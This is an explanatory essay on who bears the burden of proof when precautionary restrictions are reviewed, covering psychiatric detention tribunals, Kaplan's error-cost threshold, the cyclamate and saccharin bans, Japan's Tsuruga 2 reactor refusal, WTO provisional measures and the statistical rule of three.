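# Who Must Prove What Before a Precautionary Restriction Is Lifted

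## What does a burden of proof decide when a restriction is reviewed?

A precautionary restriction is a limit that an authority imposes because something might cause harm, before anyone has proved that it does. Regulators keep chemicals off the market on this basis, and hospitals detain psychiatric patients who have hurt nobody. Most restrictions of this kind eventually come up for review, usually because the restricted person or company (the applicant) asks for the restriction to end. The reviewer, who may be a judge, a tribunal or an official, must decide whether the danger is real enough to justify keeping the restriction.

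The evidence often does not settle whether a patient is still dangerous. Suppose one psychiatrist testifies that a patient would be dangerous outside hospital, another with equal credentials testifies that the patient would not, and the tribunal finds them equally convincing. The tribunal still has to decide, because the patient remains detained if it does nothing. The rule that determines which side loses when the tribunal remains unconvinced is called the burden of persuasion. The patient is released if the hospital bears the burden and stays if the patient bears it. In either case, the tribunal has not found that the patient is safe or dangerous.

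*Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a U.S. Supreme Court case about schooling rather than precaution, shows how the burden of proof alone can change a ruling. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities wanted their county to pay for a private school because they thought the county's own plan for him was inadequate. An administrative law judge called the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the school district. After a federal court held that the burden belonged to the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise" (evenly balanced), and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the ones seeking relief.

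### The terms

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a question to be considered at all. In California, for example, a criminal defendant who claims to be mentally unfit for trial must make a threshold showing before the court has to hold a hearing on it. The burden of persuasion applies once all the evidence is in, and a party that has met the burden of production can still lose on it. *Burdens of Persuasion in Criminal Cases* treats it as a legal rule that determines the outcome when the fact-finder is too uncertain to decide.

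The standard of proof is how confident the reviewer must be before a fact counts as proved. American courts use "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not), "clear and convincing evidence", and "beyond reasonable doubt". A standard can also be lower than even odds. According to Cooper and Davis, in *Is There a Burden of Proof in Mental Health Cases?*, British immigration tribunals ask an asylum seeker to show only a "reasonable degree of likelihood" of a well-founded fear of persecution, because people who flee often have no documents as proof.

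The default outcome is what happens if nobody proves anything. At a hearing, whoever wants a different outcome bears the burden of persuasion. A default also applies when there is no hearing. For example, a ban without an expiry date continues if nobody applies to end it, whereas a six-month order ends unless somebody renews it.

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that a court draws until the other side brings evidence against it. Some presumptions disappear once the other side produces serious contrary evidence (lawyers call these "bursting bubbles"), so they shift only the burden of production. Others hold until the other side disproves them. California presumed defendants fit to stand trial, and in Medina v. California (1992) the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this presumption was in essence a restatement of the burden of proof. The practical effect of a statutory presumption of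 danger therefore depends on how much evidence is needed to rebut it.

### Imposing a restriction and lifting it

The burden of proof can switch sides between the imposition of a restriction and a request to remove it, even if the legal test is identically worded. English mental-health law worked this way until 2001. To detain a patient for treatment, the authorities had to show that the patient had a sufficiently serious mental disorder and needed treatment in hospital. Eldergill's *The Incompatible Burden of Proof at Mental Health Review Tribunals* explains that, on review, the tribunal had a duty to discharge the patient only if it was satisfied that one of those conditions was absent. In *Regina v London South West Region Mental Health Review Tribunal* (2000), the High Court said that the criteria for admission and discharge mirrored each other, except that the burden was reversed.

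When a tribunal cannot tell whether a patient is ill, the position of the word "not" in the statute decides whether the patient is discharged. The patient stays if the statute calls for discharge only when the tribunal is satisfied that the patient is not ill, but leaves if it calls for discharge whenever the tribunal is not satisfied that the patient is ill. In 2001 the Court of Appeal declared the first wording, then used in England, incompatible with the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights, and a remedial order changed it the same year, according to the summary of *R (H) v MHRT North and East London Region*. The judges did not think the wording had kept many patients in hospital. They observed that tribunals refusing discharge usually made a positive finding that the patient was ill enough to detain, as the tribunal in this case had done.

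The reversal also occurs outside hospitals. An authority can ban a substance on suspicion and then refuse to allow it again until its makers prove it safe, as American regulators did with the sweetener cyclamate.

### How sure should the reviewer be?

A standard method, which goes back to a 1968 article by the law professor John Kaplan, derives the answer from the harm done by each of the two mistakes a reviewer can make. Wrongful restriction keeps a limit on something or someone safe, and wrongful release lifts a limit on something or someone dangerous. Let a be the harm from wrongful restriction, b the harm from wrongful release, and p the probability, on the evidence, that the danger is real.

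Keeping the restriction is a mistake only if there is no danger, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. Lifting it is a mistake only if there is danger, so its expected cost is pb. Keeping the restriction is the cheaper course when pb is larger than (1 − p)a, which rearranges to:

p > a/(a + b)

This is Kaplan's formula with slightly different letters. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* gives it for criminal verdicts, with conviction in place of restriction. Only the ratio of a to b matters. If the errors are equally bad (a = b), the threshold is 0.5, which is the preponderance standard. If wrongful restriction is three times as bad (a = 3b), the threshold is 0.75, roughly clear and convincing evidence. If it is nineteen times as bad (a = 19b), the threshold is 0.95, roughly proof beyond reasonable doubt. Blackstone's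 maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91, in the version that Günther (2026) works out for murder trials in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2018) treats such maxims as judges' estimates of how bad each error is.

Courts justify the order of the standards in much the same way, but without the algebra. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court defends preponderance as the civil default because it divides the risk of error about equally between the parties, and lists involuntary psychiatric commitment among the cases that require a higher standard. The numbers attached to the standards are less reliable than their order. *Decision Theory Reasonable Doubt and Utility Erroneous Acquittals* reports that jurors give very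 different figures for reasonable doubt depending on whether researchers ask them directly for a level of certainty or ask how good or bad each possible verdict would be.

Several of Kaplan's critics objected that the formula counts only mistakes, when correct decisions also have value and may not be equally valuable. The formula can account for this. Günther starts from a general formula with a separate value for each of the four outcomes, which reduces to a/(a + b) if a is the difference in value between rightly lifting a restriction and wrongly keeping it, and b is the difference in value between rightly keeping it and wrongly lifting it. The rule also assumes a yes-or-no choice, which is a harder limitation. Many reviewers can loosen a restriction partway, for instance by releasing a patient on conditions. If the conditions remove most of the danger and restore most of the liberty, b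 shrinks by more than a does, and the reviewer should require a higher probability of danger before insisting on full detention.

### One file, four rulings

Suppose the evidence in a case file implies a 0.4 probability of danger and a 0.6 probability of safety. The side with the burden must meet the standard of proof, so either the restricting authority must prove danger or the applicant must prove safety.

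| Who bears the burden | Standard | Must show | File shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.5 | danger above 0.5 | 0.4 | restriction ends |
| Applicant | 0.5 | safety above 0.5 | 0.6 | restriction ends |
| Authority | 0.75 | danger above 0.75 | 0.4 | restriction ends |
| Applicant | 0.75 | safety above 0.75 | 0.6 | restriction continues |

At a threshold of 0.5, it makes no difference who has the burden unless the file puts the probability at exactly 0.5. Both courses then have the same expected cost, so the formula can't determine which to choose, and Günther stipulates that ties go to the defendant. In Medina, the Supreme Court let California put the burden on defendants at the preponderance standard, reasoning that the allocation would matter only in the narrow class of cases where the evidence was evenly balanced.

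At a standard of 0.75, by contrast, an authority with the burden wins only if the probability of danger is above 0.75, and an applicant with the burden wins only if it is below 0.25. Whoever has the burden loses if the probability is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, which is half the scale. At a standard of 0.95, that range grows to nine-tenths of the scale.

Moving a high burden from one party to the other also changes the implied costs of the two errors. Requiring the applicant to prove safety at 0.75 means keeping the restriction whenever the probability of danger is at least 0.25. By the formula, this makes sense only if wrongful release is three times as bad as wrongful restriction. Requiring the authority to prove danger at 0.75 makes sense if wrongful restriction is three times as bad as wrongful release. For the file with a 0.4 probability of danger, if wrongful restriction costs 3 and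 wrongful release costs 1, keeping the restriction has an expected cost of 1.8 and lifting it 0.4. If the costs are swapped, keeping it has an expected cost of 0.6 and lifting it 1.2. So even without discussing costs, a legislature that shifts a clear-and-convincing burden from the authority to the applicant changes the implied cost ratio by a factor of nine.

Oklahoma required defendants to prove by clear and convincing evidence that they were unfit for trial. In *Cooper v. Oklahoma* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck the rule down because it let the state try people who were more likely than not unfit. The Court explicitly compared the two errors, finding that trying an unfit defendant had "dire" consequences for the defendant, while wrongly postponing a trial did the state modest harm that a later hearing could correct. Four years earlier, in *Medina*, the Court had also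 left the burden on the defendant, but Oklahoma had changed the standard of proof.

Suppose the burden reverses between imposing and lifting, so that the authority must prove danger at 0.75 to impose a restriction and the applicant must prove safety at 0.75 to have it lifted. A person with a 0.4 probability of being dangerous could not lawfully be restricted today, but would stay restricted if the restriction were already in place. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference in the facts. Eldergill cites a judge's point that a patient in hospital takes medication under supervision, so the tribunal has to ask whether the patient would keep taking it at home, which it cannot tell from the patient's present good health.

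### Who pays for the evidence

All of this assumes that the evidence already exists, but somebody has to produce it. Suppose a study that would settle whether a banned product is safe costs two million dollars, and the product would earn its maker one million. If the maker has the burden, no study happens and the ban stays. If the regulator has the burden and cannot fund the study, the ban ends. This could happen with the same standard of proof, 0.5, in both cases, and without a reviewer ever weighing the evidence and finding a tie.

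The party holding the evidence may also be reluctant to share it. In Medina, Justice O'Connor wrote that if the government had to prove a defendant fit for trial, the defendant would have less reason to cooperate with psychiatrists, because an inconclusive examination would help the defence. The majority in Schaffer thought the evidence would be evenly balanced in very few cases, but accepted that a burden on school districts might lead them to spend more on preparing plans and presenting evidence. A hearing already cost districts about $8,000 to $12,000. The majority also pointed to parents' right to see the school's records and, if they disagreed with the school's evaluation, to get an independent one at public expense. Under an arrangement like that, the party that would lose without the evidence does not always have to pay for it.

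Exact ties may also be more common than the theory implies. At oral argument in a 1994 case about a rule that gave claimants the benefit of "true doubt", a member of the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that one administrative judge seemed to have found complete equipoise four times in a year, when one would expect it to be extraordinary. The judge in Schaffer called the evidence "close" when the parents had the burden, and evenly balanced after the burden moved to the district. Reviewers do not estimate probabilities to two decimal places, and "evenly balanced" probably covers a fairly wide range on either side of 0.5. It is hard to tell from outside how often the burden decides a case. Dissenting in Medina, Justice Blackmun noted that the jury that found the defendant fit for trial might have been entirely undecided.

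### Tribunals that investigate for themselves

Some reviewing bodies say that they apply no burden of proof. They are inquisitorial, meaning that the tribunal gathers and tests evidence itself instead of judging a contest between two sides. In 1974, Lord Denning said that a claimant for British injury benefit was not a plaintiff with a burden to meet. In *Regina (Sim) v Parole Board*, decided in 2003, Lord Justice Keene called the concept of a burden of proof inappropriate when the task is to evaluate risk.

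In 2011, Cooper and Davis wanted English mental-health tribunals to drop the burden of proof on the question of risk. They imagine a patient who is floridly psychotic and apparently dangerous at the hearing, where the hospital offers no evidence beyond the fact of detention. If the hospital has the burden, the patient's lawyer can demand immediate release. Cooper and Davis doubt that any court intended this.

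The example is an argument against a burden of production. The patient's condition is itself evidence, and a tribunal that can see it and ask its own questions may well be persuaded without the hospital's help. The burden of persuasion remains, because a tribunal can investigate everything and still be in doubt. According to Cooper and Davis, the English statute as amended requires the tribunal to discharge a patient if it is not satisfied that the grounds for detention exist, so the default outcome favours the patient. Canada's review boards for people found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder work in a similar way. Their proceedings are not adversarial, in the Supreme Court's description quoted by the law firm Harper Grey, but a board must discharge the person absolutely unless it positively concludes that he or she is a significant threat to the public, as the civil-liberties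 group BCCLA explains.

Cooper and Davis are more convincing about the kind of question these tribunals face. Whether detention is "appropriate" or "justified" is partly a value judgment, and Eldergill, who thinks the burden is real, agrees that it makes little sense to call something appropriate beyond reasonable doubt. The numerical threshold is at best an aid to thought on such questions. But one side still loses when the tribunal cannot decide. In a Scottish case that reached the European Court of Human Rights in 2003, a sheriff reviewing the detention of a man named Reid had ample evidence of Reid's disorder and of the risk that he would reoffend, and the burden seems to have played no part in those findings. The experts disagreed about whether his condition was treatable, and the sheriff decided that point against Reid because Reid had the burden of proof.

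## Who must prove what before a precautionary ban is lifted?

Governments that ban something before anyone has proved it harmful usually appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that they may act against a serious threat without waiting for scientific certainty. The principle has no agreed wording. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) cites a count of 19 versions, and who has to prove what depends a good deal on the version.

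The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. It does not require anyone to prove that anything is safe, and it does not cover what happens once a measure is in force. A government that adopted a ban on these grounds could require its own regulator to justify the ban every five years, or it could keep the ban until the manufacturer proved the product safe. Both would be consistent with the declaration.

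The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists wrote in 1998, goes much further. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, however minor, and explicitly puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. Garnett and Parsons class this as "strong" precaution, which treats uncertainty itself as a reason to forbid an activity until the proponent shows that the risk is absent or acceptable. The legal scholar Noah Sachs defends this position, and Cass Sunstein rejects it.

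The European Commission's 2000 guidance falls in between. Before acting, an authority needs reasonable grounds for concern, based on a preliminary scientific evaluation. It should then review the measure as new data arrive, and someone should be responsible for producing the missing evidence, which may be the manufacturer or the regulator. Garnett and Parsons compared 15 European laws and rulings with this guidance and found that legislators had followed it inconsistently and judges had followed it somewhat more often.

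The review provision is important because, without research, any uncertainty that justified imposing a ban will also justify keeping it.

### Cyclamate

American food law adopted a strong version of precaution forty years before Wingspread. Until 1958, a company could sell a food additive without showing that it was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to show a hazard to stop the sale. That year Congress reversed the burden of proof by requiring approval before sale for all additives except those that qualified experts generally recognised as safe. The FDA put the calorie-free sweetener cyclamate, which Abbott Laboratories had sold since the early 1950s, on its list of exempt substances. By the late 1960s three-quarters of Americans were consuming it, according to Mazur and Jacobson's *Looking Back* (1999).

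Soft-drink makers generally mixed cyclamate with saccharin, an older sweetener, so in 1967 Abbott commissioned a study of the mixture. A laboratory fed rats ten parts cyclamate to one part saccharin for two years, and eight of the 60 rats (eight of 80 in Mazur and Jacobson's account) developed bladder tumours. In October 1969 the FDA took cyclamate off the exempt list and allowed it only as a drug for obese and diabetic patients. In August 1970 it ended that use because it saw no substantial evidence that cyclamate helped those patients.

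When cyclamate lost its exemption, the burden of proof shifted to Abbott, which now had to prove that cyclamate was safe to get it approved. The rat study had raised enough doubt to end the exemption, though it could not show that cyclamate alone had caused the tumours, because the rats had eaten a mixture.

Abbott petitioned for approval of cyclamate in November 1973, and the FDA refused in 1976. Abbott then obtained a formal hearing, where an administrative law judge considered whether the evidence established "to a reasonable certainty" that cyclamate does not cause cancer and, separately, that it does not cause genetic damage. The judge ruled against Abbott on both points in 1978. A new commissioner sent the case back in 1979 because the parties had not fully analysed some of the tumour data, and the judge ruled against Abbott again in February 1980. The next commissioner, Jere Goyan,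 issued the final refusal that September.

Goyan gave his reasons in the FDA's *Cyclamate (Cyclamic Acid, Calcium Cyclamate, and Sodium Cyclamate), Commissioner's Decision* (1980). He wrote that the agency had to reach one of three conclusions: that the evidence established that the additive was safe, that it established that the additive was unsafe, or that it left the question uncertain. The 1958 law prohibited approval if the data failed to "establish" that the proposed use would be safe. Uncertain data fail to establish safety just as much as damning data do, so the agency could approve an additive only if it reached the first conclusion. The old and new rules differ only in the last row of this table:

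| What the evidence establishes | Before 1958 (FDA must show a hazard) | After 1958 (maker must show safety) |
|---|---|---|
| The additive is safe | Sale continues | FDA approves |
| The additive is unsafe | FDA can stop the sale | FDA refuses |
| Neither | Sale continues | FDA refuses |

In the committee reports on the 1958 law, Congress used "safe" to mean a reasonable certainty of no harm, not absolute proof, because scientists had testified that nobody could prove any chemical completely harmless. Goyan acknowledged that this was still a hard test. He wrote that credible evidence of some harm weakens the case for safety even if it is not enough to prove harm, and he thought Congress had intended this.

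Goyan put cyclamate in the uncertain category. Many of the studies were too flawed to prove anything. Of the better ones, a significant number suggested that cyclamate caused cancer or genetic damage, without proving it. He considered the studies that had found no effect either too insensitive to rely on or not strong enough to outweigh the suggestive ones. (Abbott had objected, among other things, that the administrative law judge counted results that fell short of conventional statistical significance. Goyan rejected the objection.)

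The FDA therefore did not find that cyclamate causes cancer. The Delaney clause, a separate provision of the 1958 law, forbids approval of any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The health secretary, Robert Finch, cited that clause when he announced the original ban in 1969. In 1980, after many more studies, Goyan declined to invoke it because the evidence did not conclusively show that cyclamate causes cancer.

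In a passage that Goyan quoted, a federal court that heard a related lawsuit by Abbott in 1980 said that many scientists believed limited use of cyclamate was safe to a reasonable certainty. Others could not reach that conclusion, the court said, but "virtually no one" thought such use was demonstrably unsafe. If the court was right, the burden of proof decided the case, because the FDA could hardly have kept cyclamate off the market under the pre-1958 rule, at least for limited use.

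Abbott and a trade group, the Calorie Control Council, petitioned again in 1982. Mazur and Jacobson report that by then researchers had fed cyclamate to various animal species in about twenty new cancer studies and found no effect, even at high doses. Two attempts to replicate the original result had failed. Nobody ever established what had caused the tumours in the first rats, though researchers suspected parasites, bladder stones and contaminated cages. The FDA's own cancer committee concluded in 1984 that cyclamate was not carcinogenic. In 1985 the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, agreed, although it recommended more work on hints that cyclamate might promote the effect of other carcinogens.

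In 1989 the *Washington Post* reported that the FDA was widely expected to approve cyclamate, perhaps within the year. A senior FDA scientist told the paper that "we made a mistake". But the approval did not come. The agency had become concerned about cyclohexylamine, which forms from cyclamate in the gut. At high doses it shrank the testicles of animals, and it seemed to raise blood pressure.

The first of these suspicions, testicular atrophy, was not entirely new, although Mazur and Jacobson describe it that way. Abbott and the FDA's food bureau had already argued over it in the first proceeding, when they discussed how much cyclamate a person could safely consume each day. Goyan left that question undecided because the petition had already failed on cancer and genetic damage. This is a reasonable way to save work, but it means that an applicant can spend years answering the stated objection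 and then face another. Defenders of cyclamate compared the process to the carnival game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. Critics compared it to opening oysters, where the next one might contain a pearl. The law doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it sets no limit on how many possible harms the applicant must exclude.

The second petition was still pending in 1999, after 17 years. By then, more than 50 countries allowed cyclamate, and Abbott had lost interest. American regulations still list it among the substances prohibited in food. The FDA does not comment on pending petitions, so it is hard to say how much of the delay reflects continuing scientific doubt. The agency may simply have had no reason to hurry, because when the burden of proof is on the applicant, an unanswered petition leaves the ban in place just as a refusal would.

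The ban now looks like a wrongful restriction, at least as far as cancer is concerned. It probably did fairly little harm, because people who wanted diet drinks could switch to saccharin.

### Saccharin

In 1977 the FDA proposed to restrict saccharin too, after studies linked it to bladder cancer in rats. This time Congress intervened with the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act of 1977, which postponed any ban for 18 months, required a warning label and called for more research. Congress kept extending the postponement, so saccharin stayed on sale. In 2000 the federal National Toxicology Program took it off its list of suspected carcinogens, because the tumours in rats appeared to arise through a mechanism that does not operate in people. Congress repealed the warning label the same year.

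Two sweeteners were suspected of causing the same disease in the same species, and later research largely cleared both. The one that was off the market during the research stayed off, while the other remained on sale. The default outcome may not explain all of this, because the two cases also differed in other ways.

The biggest difference was probably the lack of a substitute. When the FDA banned cyclamate, manufacturers quickly replaced it with saccharin, and the response was comparatively mild. By 1977 saccharin was the only low-calorie sweetener left on the American market. *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners* (Cummings, 1984) argues that this is why the public was so easy to mobilise against the FDA's proposal. Industry also pressed Congress.

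The strength of the evidence does not explain why the United States banned cyclamate but allowed saccharin. Both policies were still in place in 1984, when Cummings judged that further studies had virtually cleared cyclamate and strengthened the case against saccharin. Congress turned out to be right about saccharin, but it could not have known that in 1977, when it decided that millions of dieters and diabetics should not go without a sweetener while scientists worked out the answer. In Kaplan's formula, wrongly restricting saccharin would have done more harm than wrongly restricting cyclamate, so a ban on saccharin required a higher probability of danger.

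### Tsuruga 2

Wrongly lifting a restriction could do far more harm with a nuclear reactor than with a sweetener. Japan's reactors all went offline after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. To restart a reactor, its operator has to satisfy the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that it meets safety standards that took effect in 2013. Under those standards, a reactor building may not stand on a fault that could move in the future. In *Summary of the Review Results for Tsuruga Unit 2*, NRA official Nishimura (2024) explains that this includes any fault whose movement since about 120,000 to 130,000 years ago "cannot be ruled out". The definition therefore puts the burden of proof on the operator, because a fault of unknown age counts as one that could move.

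Tsuruga 2, a reactor on the Sea of Japan coast, belongs to the Japan Atomic Power Company and has been offline since May 2011. In 2013 an expert panel working for the NRA concluded that a fault under the reactor was active. The company disagreed and applied for a restart in November 2015. The dispute eventually narrowed to the K fault, which the company had exposed in a trench about 300 metres north of the reactor. The company argued that the K fault had not moved in the relevant period and that, even if it had, it did not extend as far as the reactor.

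To show that the fault had not moved, the company looked for a sufficiently old layer of sediment lying unbroken across it, because such a layer would mean the fault had been still since the layer formed. One of the company's measurements, which estimates when grains of sediment were last exposed to light, put a layer at more than 133,000 years old, give or take about 9,000. The lower end of that range is about 124,000 years, which falls inside the window. Volcanic ash and pollen in the layers above did not settle the age either. At another spot, construction work had removed the upper layers. The K fault tends to fade out and reappear higher up, so the NRA reasoned that it might have reappeared in the missing sediment, and the company had no evidence left at that spot to rebut this.

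The argument that the fault stopped short of the reactor was weaker. The company compared crushed rock in its boreholes with the K fault on several criteria, and took a mismatch on any one of them to show that the rock and the fault were unconnected. According to Nishimura, the reviewers applied these criteria to two boreholes about two metres apart. The company's own inspection of the rock had identified a single fault running through both, but its criteria implied two different faults. A method with this inconsistency would have been weak evidence regardless of who had the burden of proof.

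The NRA refused permission on 13 November 2024, the first refusal under the 2013 standards. It found that the company had not ruled out that the K fault was active or that it ran under the reactor. The NRA did not find that either was true. This finding is equivalent to the FDA's third category.

Before the decision, the NRA had invited scientific and technical comments on its draft. It published its answers in *Results of the Call for Scientific and Technical Comments* (2024). Several people objected that every measurement has some error, so a regulator who relies on "cannot be ruled out" can reject anything. The NRA answered that the operator has primary responsibility for safety and must carry out the surveys needed to show that the plant meets the standards. One commenter asked for the NRA's own account of the order in which the sediment had formed and the fault had moved. The NRA declined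 because its role was to review the application.

The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, replied that it is difficult to prove the status of faults under a nuclear plant, but that the other operators with restart permits had all managed it, according to ABC News' *Japanese regulators disqualify a reactor under post-Fukushima safety standards*. *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), from the industry body JAIF, supports his point, reporting that operators had applied for 25 existing reactors by August 2026 and that the NRA had approved 18 and refused only Tsuruga 2.

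This shows that the test can be passed, but not that it can be passed at Tsuruga. A *Yomiuri Shimbun* editorial, as summarised by Nuclear Engineering International, noted that the site's complex geology makes it difficult to prove completely that there are no active faults. That may support the refusal, because the test should be hardest to pass where the ground is dangerous. Kamisawa, writing for a Japanese anti-nuclear group in *Denial of Approval to Restart due to Active Fault*, notes that a large and undisputedly active fault runs 250 metres from the reactor, and argues that proper scrutiny would have stopped the plant from being built.

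A better objection is that the test ignores how likely the danger is. Takada, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, used the Tsuruga case to argue before Japan's Atomic Energy Commission for decisions based on quantified risk (*Fault Risk Assessment and Regulatory Position*, 2026). The regulator would then estimate the probability that the ground moves and the damage that would result. Kaplan's formula also makes the decision depend on probability. If a wrongful release is a thousand times as bad as a wrongful restriction, the regulator should keep the reactor shut whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.001. That threshold is very demanding, but an operator could in principle get below it without ruling out the danger. In practice, experts who cannot agree whether a fault has moved in 120,000 years may not agree on a probability either.

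The company also damaged its own case. It admitted 1,140 errors in its review documents, and the reviewers discovered that it had rewritten borehole records used to assess the faults. The NRA suspended the review until it could check that the company had changed its procedures. After the review resumed, the company reported another 157 errors in December 2022 and eight more in March 2023, and the NRA suspended the review again. One public commenter complained that many of the errors were trivial. Yamanaka nevertheless blamed the company's cover-ups and mistakes for repeatedly disrupting a review that had lasted more than eight years. The formal grounds for refusal were purely geological, but *Yomiuri* thought distrust of the company might have had a large influence.

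Chubu Electric wanted to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, a plant on the Pacific coast. It told the NRA that it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average to represent the strongest likely earthquake. But employees had picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). An outside committee of lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Staff had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data, World Nuclear News reported in *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Chubu withdrew its applications in September 2026.

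Both cases show a drawback of making the applicant prove safety. The party with the most to gain from one answer also produces most of the evidence. Neither company was allowed to restart. But an approval based on undetected falsified data would look like any other approval, so we can infer little from these two failed attempts about how often falsification succeeds.

The refusal of Tsuruga 2 may not be permanent. The NRA has not ordered the company to dismantle the reactor, because its spent fuel is safely cooled. The company began new surveys in September 2025, and they were still under way in August 2026, according to Japan Atomic Power's *Recent Status of the Tsuruga Power Station* (2026). It plans to drill deep beneath the trench to date the fault, and to excavate down to bedrock towards the reactor building to show that the fault does not reach it. JAIF reports that this should take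 about two years, after which the company intends to reapply. Even if it succeeds, it will still have to show that the rest of the plant meets the standards, because the NRA ruled only on the K fault, much as Goyan ruled only on cancer and genetic damage.

Few applicants could afford to continue like this. Japan Atomic Power has no working reactor, but five large electricity companies pay it about 90 billion yen (roughly $585 million) a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

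### Provisional bans under trade law

Under international trade law, by contrast, the government that imposes a ban has to look for the missing evidence. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, known as the SPS Agreement, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as pests and contaminated food. WTO members may not normally maintain such rules without sufficient scientific evidence. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a government to adopt a provisional measure based on the information available, but the government must seek the additional information needed for "a more objective assessment of risk" and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

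The restricting authority has a duty to produce evidence for as long as the measure lasts. The burden of persuasion is separate, and a government that complains about another's measure generally has to make an initial case before the other has to answer it. Foster argues in *Science and the Precautionary Principle in International Courts and Tribunals* that once a party invoking precaution has proved that a risk is serious enough, tribunals should not also require scientific certainty about the size of the risk.

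A dispute between the United States and Japan, which the WTO's Appellate Body decided in February 1999, shows how the article works. Japan banned walnuts and several fruits from the United States to keep out the codling moth, an orchard pest. Exporters could get the ban lifted for a product by showing that fumigation killed the moth, but Japan required a separate demonstration for each variety, so a treatment that worked on one variety of apple had to be tested again on the next. The United States argued that no evidence showed the variety made a difference.

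Japan unsuccessfully defended the tests as a provisional measure under Article 5.7. The information it had gathered did not address whether fumigation worked differently on different varieties, which was the point in doubt. The Appellate Body held that a "reasonable period" depends on the circumstances, including how difficult the evidence is to obtain. In this case the evidence would have been relatively easy to obtain, yet Japan had not reviewed the requirement in the four years since the agreement took effect. By comparison, the FDA had by then been holding the second cyclamate petition for 17 years.

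Article 5.7 has limits. Only another government can bring a case under it, so a domestic manufacturer in Abbott's position could not have used it. A review may conclude that the measure should stay, and the reasonable period could be long if the research is difficult. Japan abolished the variety-by-variety tests at the end of 1999, but its ban on untreated fruit remained because the American complaint had been only about the tests.

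## Why is safety harder to prove than danger?

Abbott Laboratories and Japan Atomic Power both had to prove that something would not happen, and both failed. A single case can be enough to prove danger, such as a boiler that explodes in normal use. Safety is harder to prove because the claim covers every case, including those nobody has seen yet, so no number of intact boilers can prove that the next one will hold.

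A single bad case proves danger only when its cause is obvious. Some people who take a new drug have heart attacks, but so do some people who never took it, and researchers have to compare the two groups before they can blame the drug. So danger can be hard to prove too, and how much harder it is to prove safety depends on the numbers.

### The rule of three

Testing cannot show that harm never occurs, but it can put a limit on how often it does. The simplest case is a series of trials without a single failure. Suppose each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n trials in a row succeed is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable coincidence. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely, so the largest p they cannot rule out satisfies:

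(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such series would have no failures. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can therefore rule out only disaster rates above about 3%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when someone reports a complication rate of zero.

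To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 17,400 more trials, or 47,400 in total. This is because the probability of seeing at most one failure is approximately (1 + x)e^(−x), where x is the number of trials multiplied by the failure rate, and this probability falls to 0.05 when x is about 4.74.

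Rare harms matter when many people are exposed. In *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*, Beasley and Tamura consider a drug that 1,000 patients have taken without a particular side effect. The true rate of that side effect could still be as high as 1 in 333. At that rate, if 20 million people took the drug, about 60,000 would have the side effect.

The derivation multiplies the same probability n times, which is valid only if the trials are independent and equally risky, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. For example, thirty thousand doses from one vaccine batch count as only one test of whether the factory contaminates its batches.

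The trials also have to resemble real use. Senn (1993) gives the example of a treatment that is highly toxic in combination with another drug, but was tested in a trial that excluded patients taking that drug. If a side effect takes five years to appear, a one-year trial will miss it however many patients it has. Software, including AI models, may later receive inputs that nobody thought to test. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* argues that only relatively modest claims about software reliability can be scientifically justified.

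Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic because it ignores what was known before the trials. If a product differs only slightly from one that has failed once in a million uses, 1,000 trials without a failure shouldn't lead anyone to conclude that it might well fail once in 333. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" and using all the available information, and warns that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. This is sensible advice for a single decision-maker, but the two sides in a dispute over a restriction will probably disagree about how relevant the earlier product is.

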